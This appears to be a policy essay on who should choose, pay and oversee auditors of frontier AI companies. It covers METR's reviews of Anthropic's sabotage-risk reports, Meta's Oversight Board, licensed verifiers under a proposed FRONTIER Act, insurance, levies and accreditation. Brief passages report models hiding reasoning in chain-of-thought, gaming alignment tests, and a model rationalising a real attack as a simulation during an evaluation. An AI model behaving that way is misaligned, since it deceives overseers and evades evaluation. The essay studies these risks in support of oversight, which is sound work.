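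Anthropic still gave METR's staff access afterwards for a further assessment, which ran from August to October, and the employee-like access it announced in October came without a veto. Anthropic's August report also included an estimate of how much AI progress had sped up. This was closer to the evidence METR had asked for than an opinion survey, though METR's review may not have been why Anthropic included it.

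METR's criticism deserves considerable weight because METR made it despite having some reason to keep Anthropic happy, and any reader can see what is wrong with the survey question. METR's agreement that the risk was very low calls for more caution because it favors Anthropic. It rested on METR's own tests and on the model's record in public use, which outsiders can at least check.

METR has reached similar verdicts before and since. In October 2025 it agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the same risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but called several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. In November METR again agreed that the risk was low, but doubted that the models were below the warning threshold. We can't tell from the reviews alone whether METR carefully evaluated models that really were low-risk or felt free to dispute everything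 except the conclusion Anthropic cared about most.

### What a veto hides

METR's contracts also limit what a reader can infer from the reviews that exist. Suppose companies can block the sound auditor's reports in the example, and every company that fails does so. A reader who knows that a company had an audit, and sees no report, should lower their confidence from 80% to 20%, just as if they had read the failing report. But if only half of the companies commission audits, and the reader doesn't know which, a missing report lowers confidence only to 70%.

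It was useful that Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, because outsiders would have noticed if Anthropic had then vetoed its publication. The companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, could withdraw without outsiders knowing they had taken part.

When a company has the right to redact a report, the report still appears, but readers may be unable to judge it, as with much of METR's November assessment.

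### Auditors on the company's own staff

Internal auditors sometimes expose the companies that employ them. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper ran internal audit at WorldCom, an American telephone company. Her team found that WorldCom had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments, which made it look profitable. Her boss, the finance chief Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead. In June WorldCom dismissed Sullivan and announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion. Its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed the fraud.

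Under professional standards, the head of internal audit should answer to the board, which should approve that person's appointment, pay and dismissal. This protects the auditor from the managers whose work is under review, but it doesn't help much if the board also prefers not to learn about problems.

The nearest equivalent at Anthropic is its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments. Anthropic (2025) asked both this team and METR to review a pilot report on sabotage, and published their reviews with it. Both accepted the report's main conclusion but disputed parts of its reasoning. Insiders have an advantage in access to information. When Anthropic redacted parts of its later sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it gave the team the redacted text.

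The two reviews were more useful together than either would have been alone. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the internal team's draft both before and after redaction, so it could have noticed if a serious objection had been removed. METR's questions also led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that learns to write harmless-looking thoughts may also learn to hide harmful ones. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

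METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, a sensible way to test an official account, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into its models.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff draft a risk report and collect feedback from colleagues. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy then decide whether the assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint directors, normally receive the report and the feedback after that decision. An internal critic can therefore reach people above the chief executive, but usually too late to stop the approval.

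In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) gave the trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, on the blog thezvi, noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report. The policy requires an outside review only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important evidence. Anthropic's own estimate of its speed-up, just under two, therefore meant that no review was required, though METR reviewed that section of the report anyway.

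Even a company's reports on itself are worth reading for the bad news. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one admission in Anthropic's August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Few readers will doubt this admission, because Anthropic had no reason to invent it.

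But in-house checks had left the gap open for eleven months, and it wasn't the only problem found late. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, described incidents in which Anthropic's models misbehaved during evaluations. The earliest happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. In one case, the Mythos 5 model recognised that publishing a package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office doubts that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

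### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created a separate body, the Oversight Board, that can overrule its decisions to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram or leave them up. The board began hearing cases in 2020. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund it and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trust pays the members, so Meta can't cut their pay after a decision it dislikes. But Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped pick the other members, and it decides whether to add money when the trust runs low.

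In 2021 the board decided 20 cases and overturned Meta in 14 of them. This is good evidence that the board doesn't simply approve whatever Meta does, since a compromised body would hardly ever produce such a record. The 70% figure is not an estimate of how often Meta's decisions are wrong, because the board picks a few hard cases from an enormous number of appeals.

But losing a case has few consequences for Meta. The board's rulings on individual posts are binding, but its advice on wider policy isn't. In 2023 the board told Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later complained that Meta had made these changes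 hastily.

The board also depends on Meta for facts. In 2021 it said Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a system that gave prominent users special treatment. The board learned much of what it needed to know from press reports based on leaked documents.

So the trust seems to have protected the board's willingness to contradict Meta, but it gave the board no more information about the decisions Meta cares about most, and no more power over them. An AI company could copy this arrangement without giving up much control. It could let a well-funded board overrule Claude's or ChatGPT's refusals in individual conversations, while still deciding for itself whether to release the next model.

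### Rivals testing each other

A competitor has the opposite bias to a hired auditor, so readers should give more weight to its praise than to its criticism. Suppose a hostile auditor fails 40% of compliant companies and 95% of noncompliant ones. A reader who was 80% confident that a company was compliant would become 98% confident after a pass, and would still be 63% confident after a fail.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 model was overall at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but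 made them less useful.

Anthropic's praise of o3 is probably the most informative of these results, since it was praising a competitor to its own disadvantage. Its criticism of GPT-4o needs more support, though others could test that model themselves.

Though rivals, the companies also had a reason to go easy on each other. Each knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, and a harsh report might have invited one in return. Accounting firms had a similar reason to be lenient with one another, and Deloitte's review of Andersen illustrates the risk. Each company also used tests it had developed in-house, which may have suited its own models.

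A company's rivals can't easily test what it keeps private. The 2025 exercise covered models that were already public, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is likely to let the other read its training records. Commercial disputes can also disrupt ordinary access. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms, though Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing.

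### Publishing the evidence

METR's review of the staff survey was persuasive partly because readers could look at the answer options and see the flaw for themselves. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside investigators should aim for this "evidence transparency", which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind a conclusion so that other people can form their own view.

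Cotra argues in part that it is too early to talk of "verifying" AI companies. The companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way of measuring the danger. A model may score well on an alignment test because it learned in training to game the test. Cotra would rather have investigators produce evidence by forming specific hypotheses and finding ways to test them.

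Published evidence would let companies copy one another's safety methods in enough detail to see whether they work. It would also bring in scientists who don't work for any AI company and have less to gain from rapid progress. Most importantly here, it would let outsiders evaluate the evaluators. Nobody can tell from a verdict alone whether an evaluator did a good job. Requiring evaluators to show their evidence and methods would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

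The example from the start of this section gives a rough idea of the gain. Suppose the compromised auditor has to publish its evidence, and outside experts expose half of its false passes within a few months. A pass that survives those months raises confidence to about 91%, compared with 83% for a pass without published evidence, even though the auditor is no more independent than before.

All of this depends on someone competent reading the evidence. A hospital wouldn't read it, and academics may not bother if the report is dull. The evaluator could also fake its data. Cotra accepts that outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying outright, but hopes they won't also have to trust the evaluators' scientific judgement. In METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, the investigators published an appendix on their methods but withheld their prompts and code. Cotra still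 thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as the investigators.

Secrecy is the harder limit, because if nobody outside sees the key evidence, the chance of exposing a false pass falls towards zero and the reader is back at 83%. The missing evidence won't be a random sample either, because the company chooses what to remove. Anthropic gives evaluators deep access because it can't publish everything they see. So publishing evidence helps least with the private information that outsiders most need an evaluator to examine.

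### When is a dependent evaluator good enough?

An evaluator that a company pays, owns or can shut out may still be able to validate a claim under these conditions:

- The claim is specific enough to be wrong. "The model refused 990 of these 1,000 requests" qualifies, and "the risk is acceptable" doesn't.
- Outsiders can repeat the test or inspect the evidence, and some of them are likely to do it.
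- The evaluator chooses the method and the sample, including which employees to interview.
- Readers know that the evaluation is taking place, so the company can't quietly bury it.
- The evaluator has published findings that hurt this company or another client, on something that mattered.
- Somebody who can act on the full report receives it, as the chair of WorldCom's audit committee did.

Few evaluations will meet all of these conditions, and the first two matter most. If anyone can repeat a test on a public model, it hardly matters who paid for the original.

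A dependent evaluator can't validate a claim by its word alone when:

- The finding is reassuring and the evidence for it is secret.
- The company selected the evidence, or went back only to the witnesses who gave unwelcome answers.
- The company can block the report without anyone knowing that it existed.
- The evaluator helped design the safeguard it is judging.
- A mistake would stay hidden for years, so the evaluator's reputation isn't really at stake.

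Outsiders may or may not be able to check Accenture's reports on Claude. If Faculty publishes the questions it used to test a public model, other people can rerun them right away. But if it reports that Anthropic has an unreleased model under control, and the logs stay inside the company, readers should trust that statement only slightly more than the same statement from Anthropic.

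## Who should choose, pay and oversee AI auditors?

Anthropic chose Accenture, pays it and can replace it, but someone else could hold those powers. Reformers have suggested giving them to governments, insurers, a common fund or charitable donors. Others would leave them with the AI companies but limit how the companies use them.

### Companies hire auditors under stricter rules

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal, would let companies keep hiring their own auditors for now. Its lead author is Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They propose that the person leading an audit own no shares directly in the company, and that everyone else on the team disclose any they own. People who move between AI companies and audit firms would face a cooling-off period, whichever way they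 move. If that excluded too many experts, someone who had recently left a company could still work on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit.

An audit firm should also avoid depending on one client for much of its revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but the proposal doesn't set a figure for AI because there are so few leading companies. A firm would need at least seven clients to meet a 15% limit and at least ten to meet a 10% limit.

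The proposal also defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an audit could have missed.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, from the outside, and some internal information | No glaring problems, if the company's statements are true |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some of the internals of key systems, training and testing records, staff in several departments | The company's wider practices also look sound, but fraud could go unnoticed |
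| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and any process or decision | Subtle errors would probably have come to light |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, including hardware, with several separate teams and surprise inspections | The company isn't hiding anything important |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI companies in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. They don't think anyone can yet carry out audits at the two higher levels. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. These labels would help readers, but they describe what the auditor could see, and an auditor friendly to the company could still have excellent access.

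These rules have the great advantage that companies and auditors can adopt them without waiting for a legislature. But a company can still drop an auditor it dislikes, and Brundage and colleagues accept that a ban on fees tied to results doesn't solve this problem. They wanted to see progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, though they didn't recommend one. As of December 2026, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly.

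OpenAI would write a similar arrangement into law. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares OpenAI's proposal with Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's, a developer would hire its own auditor and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would set only the audit method, whereas Anthropic would have CAISI decide what outcome counts as safe. Like New York's hiring law, OpenAI's proposal has the weakness of setting no minimum result.

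### Governments license competing verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that the government decide what safety outcomes it wants and license private organisations to check for them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these organisations, which would compete to find better ways of checking.

The case for this design is that legislators understand advanced AI less well than the companies do, and any test they wrote into law would soon be out of date. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the idea of licensing verifiers for this reason. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, add that a legal requirement would create a market that would draw engineers and security researchers into careers outside the AI companies. Freedman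 runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for such laws.

The most detailed version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July with Democrat Lori Trahan. Its strictest rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress it. A new official in the Department of Commerce would license the verifiers and write the rules on conflicts of interest.

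A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The secretary could then suspend the model, initially for up to 45 days. METR has no comparable way to get its findings acted on.

But the bill's safety standard is loose. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing 10,000 deaths, or 100 on average, could pass if the verifier expected its medical uses to save 200 lives. A hopeful estimate of the benefits would therefore favour the developer. Each verifier would also propose its own tests and measures when applying for a licence.

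AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers, which would reward verifiers for being lenient. The small market makes this incentive stronger. If three verifiers each had two clients who paid the same amount, a verifier that lost one client would lose half its income from this work.

Fathom replies that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work doesn't hold up. That is a heavier penalty than losing a client, but it applies only if somebody notices the bad work. Suppose a lenient verifier passes five models, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. There is about a 78% chance that none of them does within five years, in which case the verifier's record would look perfect. The bill also lets the government act before a disaster, for example if a verifier departs seriously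 from its approved plan. To use that power well, the government would need people who can repeat some of the tests.

None of this is federal law yet. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills.

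If it did pass, it would stop states from imposing new duties on outside auditing of catastrophic AI risks. California couldn't then demand stricter verifiers if the federal ones proved lenient. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state. Connecticut enacted a law this spring that lets the state approve up to five verifiers in a pilot. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia is studying the idea.

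### Insurers risk their own money

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer before setting a price, and would lose money if it underestimated the risk. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would risk its own capital, whereas a lenient auditor mostly risks its reputation.

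Insurers have made people safer before. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. The Institute for Law and AI explains that insurers reduce risk because it lets them offer cheaper policies and pay fewer claims. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how their customers drive. Trout and Dattani have an interest in the argument, since they work for an AI insurance business, the AI Underwriting Company.

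Insurers don't always inspect what they cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Insurers priced the risk but did little to reduce it. They also can't see which AI models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Freedman and Hadfield think insurers need independent verifiers before they can cover catastrophic AI risks. Insurance may therefore depend on the auditors it is supposed to replace, though insurers would at least have a reason to hire strict ones.

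The harder problem is that the possible losses could far exceed what an insurer would have to pay. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, but the developer's policy pays at most $10 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year for society, of which the insurer bears $10 million. An audit programme that halved the risk would save society $500 million a year but save the insurer only $5 million. If the programme cost $20 million, an insurer concerned only with its own losses wouldn't pay for it.

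The American nuclear industry has a partial solution, in which each plant buys private insurance and the owners of all the plants share any accident costs above that coverage, up to roughly $16 billion in total. Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover the largest AI losses and charge developers a compulsory fee based on their risk. In the example, the fee could approach $1 billion a year, which would give a developer a strong reason to halve its risk. But the government would have to estimate the risk of a very rare event, and the developer would also have a strong reason to lobby for a low estimate.

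AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which could be a condition of a developer's licence. Investors put up money, which is held in safe assets, and the developer pays them interest. If a defined catastrophe happens, the investors lose their money and it is used to help cover the damage. The money is certain to be available, whereas an insurer might fail, and a rise in the interest rate would be a public sign that investors were worried. Someone independent would still have to decide whether an event met the definition of a catastrophe.

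None of these methods could compensate anyone for human extinction. Trout accepts that governments can't pay for an existential disaster either. A fee charged in advance could still discourage risk-taking, but nobody would learn from claims that the fee was too low. Insurance therefore seems better suited to faulty code, leaked data and bad medical advice than to the dangers that METR and Apollo study. *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes a role for insurance mainly in everyday uses of AI.

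### Government institutes do the work themselves

A government institute doesn't depend on AI companies for business. It can show secret evidence about weapons to people with security clearance, and a legislature can give it the right to enter a company. Britain's AISI already has the technical skill, as it showed by breaking GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. It couldn't make OpenAI wait for a second check, but Parliament could give it that power over companies that operate in Britain.

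Staffing seriously limits what government auditors can do. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, AISI has over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, and CAISI has substantially less. Anthropic's planned spending on its work with Accenture averages more than twice AISI's budget. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs a specialist for every role in the development team (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). A government that paid civil service salaries would struggle to hire such a team, because the same people could join the companies they would be auditing.

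Governments also have their own interests. They want investment, they buy AI for their armed forces, and their ministers want to avoid embarrassment. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose head the president can dismiss at any time. In September President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", then signed a safety accord with AI executives on the 29th. A CAISI director might have found it much harder to publish an alarming report at the start of that month than at the end.

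A legislature could reduce this pressure by giving the director a fixed term, setting the budget several years ahead and allowing higher pay. Institutes in different countries could also test the same model, since a government that wanted to hide a finding couldn't easily silence foreign institutes. But most leading AI companies are American, and institutes in other countries usually need the companies' permission to test unreleased models.

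### A levy funds auditors whom a public body assigns

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. AI companies would contribute money but couldn't use it to reward favorable reports. In the stronger version of this plan, the law would require every large developer to pay, and a public body would assign the auditor.

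Money for AI audits would be easy to raise. If six companies only just met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold, they would together spend about $20 billion a year on AI development. A 1% levy on that spending would raise about $200 million a year, as much as Anthropic's deal with Accenture is worth on average.

This design also has the best evidence, which comes from the Gujarat experiment. However, that experiment included back-checks and had far more auditors to choose from than an AI fund would. Companies would object to giving an unfamiliar auditor access to their secrets, especially one who had just left a rival.

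The public body could first decide which auditors have the right skills and no serious conflicts, then choose among them at random. It shouldn't let companies reject an auditor without giving a reason. If one of three qualified auditors is strict, a company has a one-in-three chance of getting that auditor, but it could reduce that chance to zero if it were allowed to strike one name. A company with a real worry about its secrets could explain it to the public body, which would decide whether to choose another auditor.

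Assigned auditors would still want to please the body that assigns them. If its board came mostly from the industry, the auditors might become lenient. The staff of a fund that exists because people fear AI might also prefer auditors who find dangers. Publishing each assignment and the reasons for it would help outsiders notice either pattern, though with a dozen audits a year that could take a long time.

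### Donors pay

Charitable donors already support much of this work, and they can act faster than a legislature. An evaluator funded by donations has no fee to lose and can investigate a company that would never hire it. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff over two years.

Some of AVERI's donors have a stake in AI policy. They include Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit from compulsory insurance. Two of the insurer's staff also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls insurers "natural principals" for auditing. The paper does not go so far as to recommend that insurers pay for audits, so the tie may have made no difference, but readers should know about it. Unlike METR, AVERI also accepts money from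 former employees of AI companies and from current employees who are not executives. Brundage says these donors want more accountability, which is probably true of people who give to such a cause.

An evaluator can reduce any one donor's influence by raising money from many donors, and a large endowment would protect it from the influence of them all. Neither would give it access to a company that doesn't want to let it in. Philanthropy therefore works best for testing publicly available models, developing new methods and criticising other people's audits.

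### How the designs compare

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor | Main remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hires under safeguards | The AI company | The AI company | The AI company | Hope of keeping the client |
| Licensed verifiers | The AI company, from a licensed list | The AI company | Probably the company; the government can revoke the licence | Leniency the government won't notice |
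| Insurance | The insurer | The AI company, through its premium | The insurer, though the company can change insurers | Indifference to losses above the policy limit |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The government | Political pressure |
| Levy and assignment | A public body | AI companies, through the levy | The public body | Wish to please the public body |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator and its donors | Donors | Donors can stop paying; companies can end access | Donors' interests and the need for access |

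Paying auditors from a levy and assigning them to AI companies leaves the companies with the least influence, so it looks like the best choice for claims that outsiders can't test. This system needs a law, but Congress could set up most of it by amending the FRONTIER Act. The bill already creates an official who licenses verifiers and collects a registration fee from large developers. That official could also assign a verifier to each developer and collect the levy that pays for it. Government institutes could repeat a sample of the tests, and insurers could deal with everyday harms.

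However, the commerce secretary would appoint this official, so a secretary who wanted AI companies to grow quickly could choose someone who would assign them lenient verifiers.

### Who checks the checkers?

Any overseer can be lazy or corrupt, and so can whoever oversees the overseer. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on the design of institutions, addressed this problem in his prize lecture, "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?" He pointed out that people can break the rules, for example by taking bribes. An institution works only if people, including the enforcers, still do best by following the rules when they could break them.

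A simple chain of overseers can fail if nobody checks the person at the top. Suppose an auditor fears an inspector, who fears a minister. If the minister doesn't care about bad inspections, the inspector has no reason to do them well, and the auditor no longer has reason to fear the inspector. Adding another official above the minister only moves the problem to that official. The chain holds if the person at the top would enforce the rules without a superior, either from conscience or because voters are watching.

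Checkers can also check one another, so that none goes unchecked. Suppose a company would pay up to 50 to hide a dangerous result. If one auditor has the evidence and would gain 20 by reporting it, perhaps in reputation, the company can buy that auditor's silence for a little over 20. If three auditors each have the evidence and would each gain 20, the company must pay more than 60 in total, which exceeds the 50 it is willing to pay. Mutual checking can therefore end the regress if each checker can see the evidence, gains more from exposing a failure than from ignoring it, and can't easily agree with the others to keep quiet.

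Deloitte's clean report on Andersen suggests that America's accounting firms failed the second condition when they reviewed one another. Nuclear plant owners have had a better reason to be strict. After the accident at Three Mile Island, they founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, because a disaster at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

AI evaluators don't yet meet the conditions. Usually only one evaluator sees the important evidence, and evaluators share donors, board members and friends, so exposing a colleague's mistake would bring more trouble than reward. A fund could improve this by giving two evaluators the same records and paying a bonus to either one that found a serious error in the other's work. Someone else would have to confirm the error, because the bonus would also tempt evaluators to invent one. Evaluators from different countries, with different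 donors, would find it harder to agree to keep quiet about each other's errors.

### Inspecting the auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on America's accounting board. It would be a nonprofit, so that it could pay more than the government does, but the government would approve its standards. It could repeat an audit with the same access the original auditor had, and withdraw an auditor's credentials. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, which is a sensible response to the accounting board's recent troubles because no single administration could replace everyone.

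Inspection should work better in AI than in accounting in one respect, because there are so few AI audits that an inspector could repeat them all. Suppose an inspector repeats one audit in five and spots a bad one 60% of the time when repeating it. A careless accounting firm that does ten bad audits has about a 72% chance of being caught, while an AI evaluator that does two has only a 23% chance. If there were a dozen AI audits a year and the inspector repeated every one, the evaluator's chance of being caught would rise to 84%.

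The FRONTIER Act would create a milder check by having the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the AI industry. The office couldn't punish a verifier, but because it doesn't answer to the commerce secretary, it could also criticise the official who had licensed a bad verifier.

### Accreditation

Most industries check their testers and certifiers through accreditation. Under international standards from ISO and IEC, an accreditation body assesses whether a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers firms that certify management systems and bars them from certifying a system on which they have recently given advice. ISO/IEC 17011 sets rules for the accreditation bodies, which also evaluate one another under international agreements.

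AI needs something like this. Shea Brown, who runs an AI assurance firm, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients can't tell which evaluators are able to do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a basic credential, with extra ones for specialties such as biosecurity. A hospital that had never heard of Apollo could then at least see that someone had examined Apollo's competence.

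But accreditation mostly covers procedures and skills, which depend on having something definite to test. A laboratory can show that it measures lead in water correctly because other laboratories can measure the same sample. There is no agreed measure of whether a model is secretly working against its developer. Companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, and Anthropic has been certified since January 2025. Certification shows that a company has an orderly process for handling risk, but its models could still be dangerous.

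Under accreditation, the company still pays the certifier. In 2012, an accredited firm certified a Pakistani clothing factory weeks before a fatal fire there.

### Liability for a false pass

If a developer went bankrupt after a disaster, the victims might sue the auditor that had called its model safe. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse collapsed after it was caught filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, so women sued the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which had approved the company's quality system. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV had been negligent.

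American law has often made it harder for people who didn't hire the auditor to sue over a bad audit. In 1931 New York's highest court ruled that a lender who had relied on a careless audit couldn't sue the auditors for negligence. The judges feared that one mistake could make an auditor owe unlimited sums to people it had never heard of. Some states have since relaxed the rule, but nobody knows how courts would treat an AI evaluation.

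Unlimited liability for auditors could do more harm than good. A nonprofit auditor with $5 million can't pay a $1 billion claim, so raising the claim to $10 billion wouldn't make it more careful. It might instead refuse to examine the most dangerous models. An AI company could also punish an auditor for an honest report by threatening to sue. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes a "safe harbour" to protect auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice.

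That protection must not leave victims with nobody to sue. The danger is greatest under a law like SB 813, where passing an audit would shield the developer. If the auditor had a safe harbour as well, a hospital harmed by a wrongly certified model might get no compensation from either. Connecticut's approach is safer because the developer can still lose in court.

A reasonable compromise would let people who relied on a published audit sue the auditor for carelessness, with damages capped at perhaps ten times the auditor's fee, and no cap if the auditor had lied. For a $5 million audit, the cap would be $50 million, and the auditor would have to carry insurance for that amount. Brown would like to see insurance designed for AI auditors, and insurers would have their own reason to examine how auditors work.
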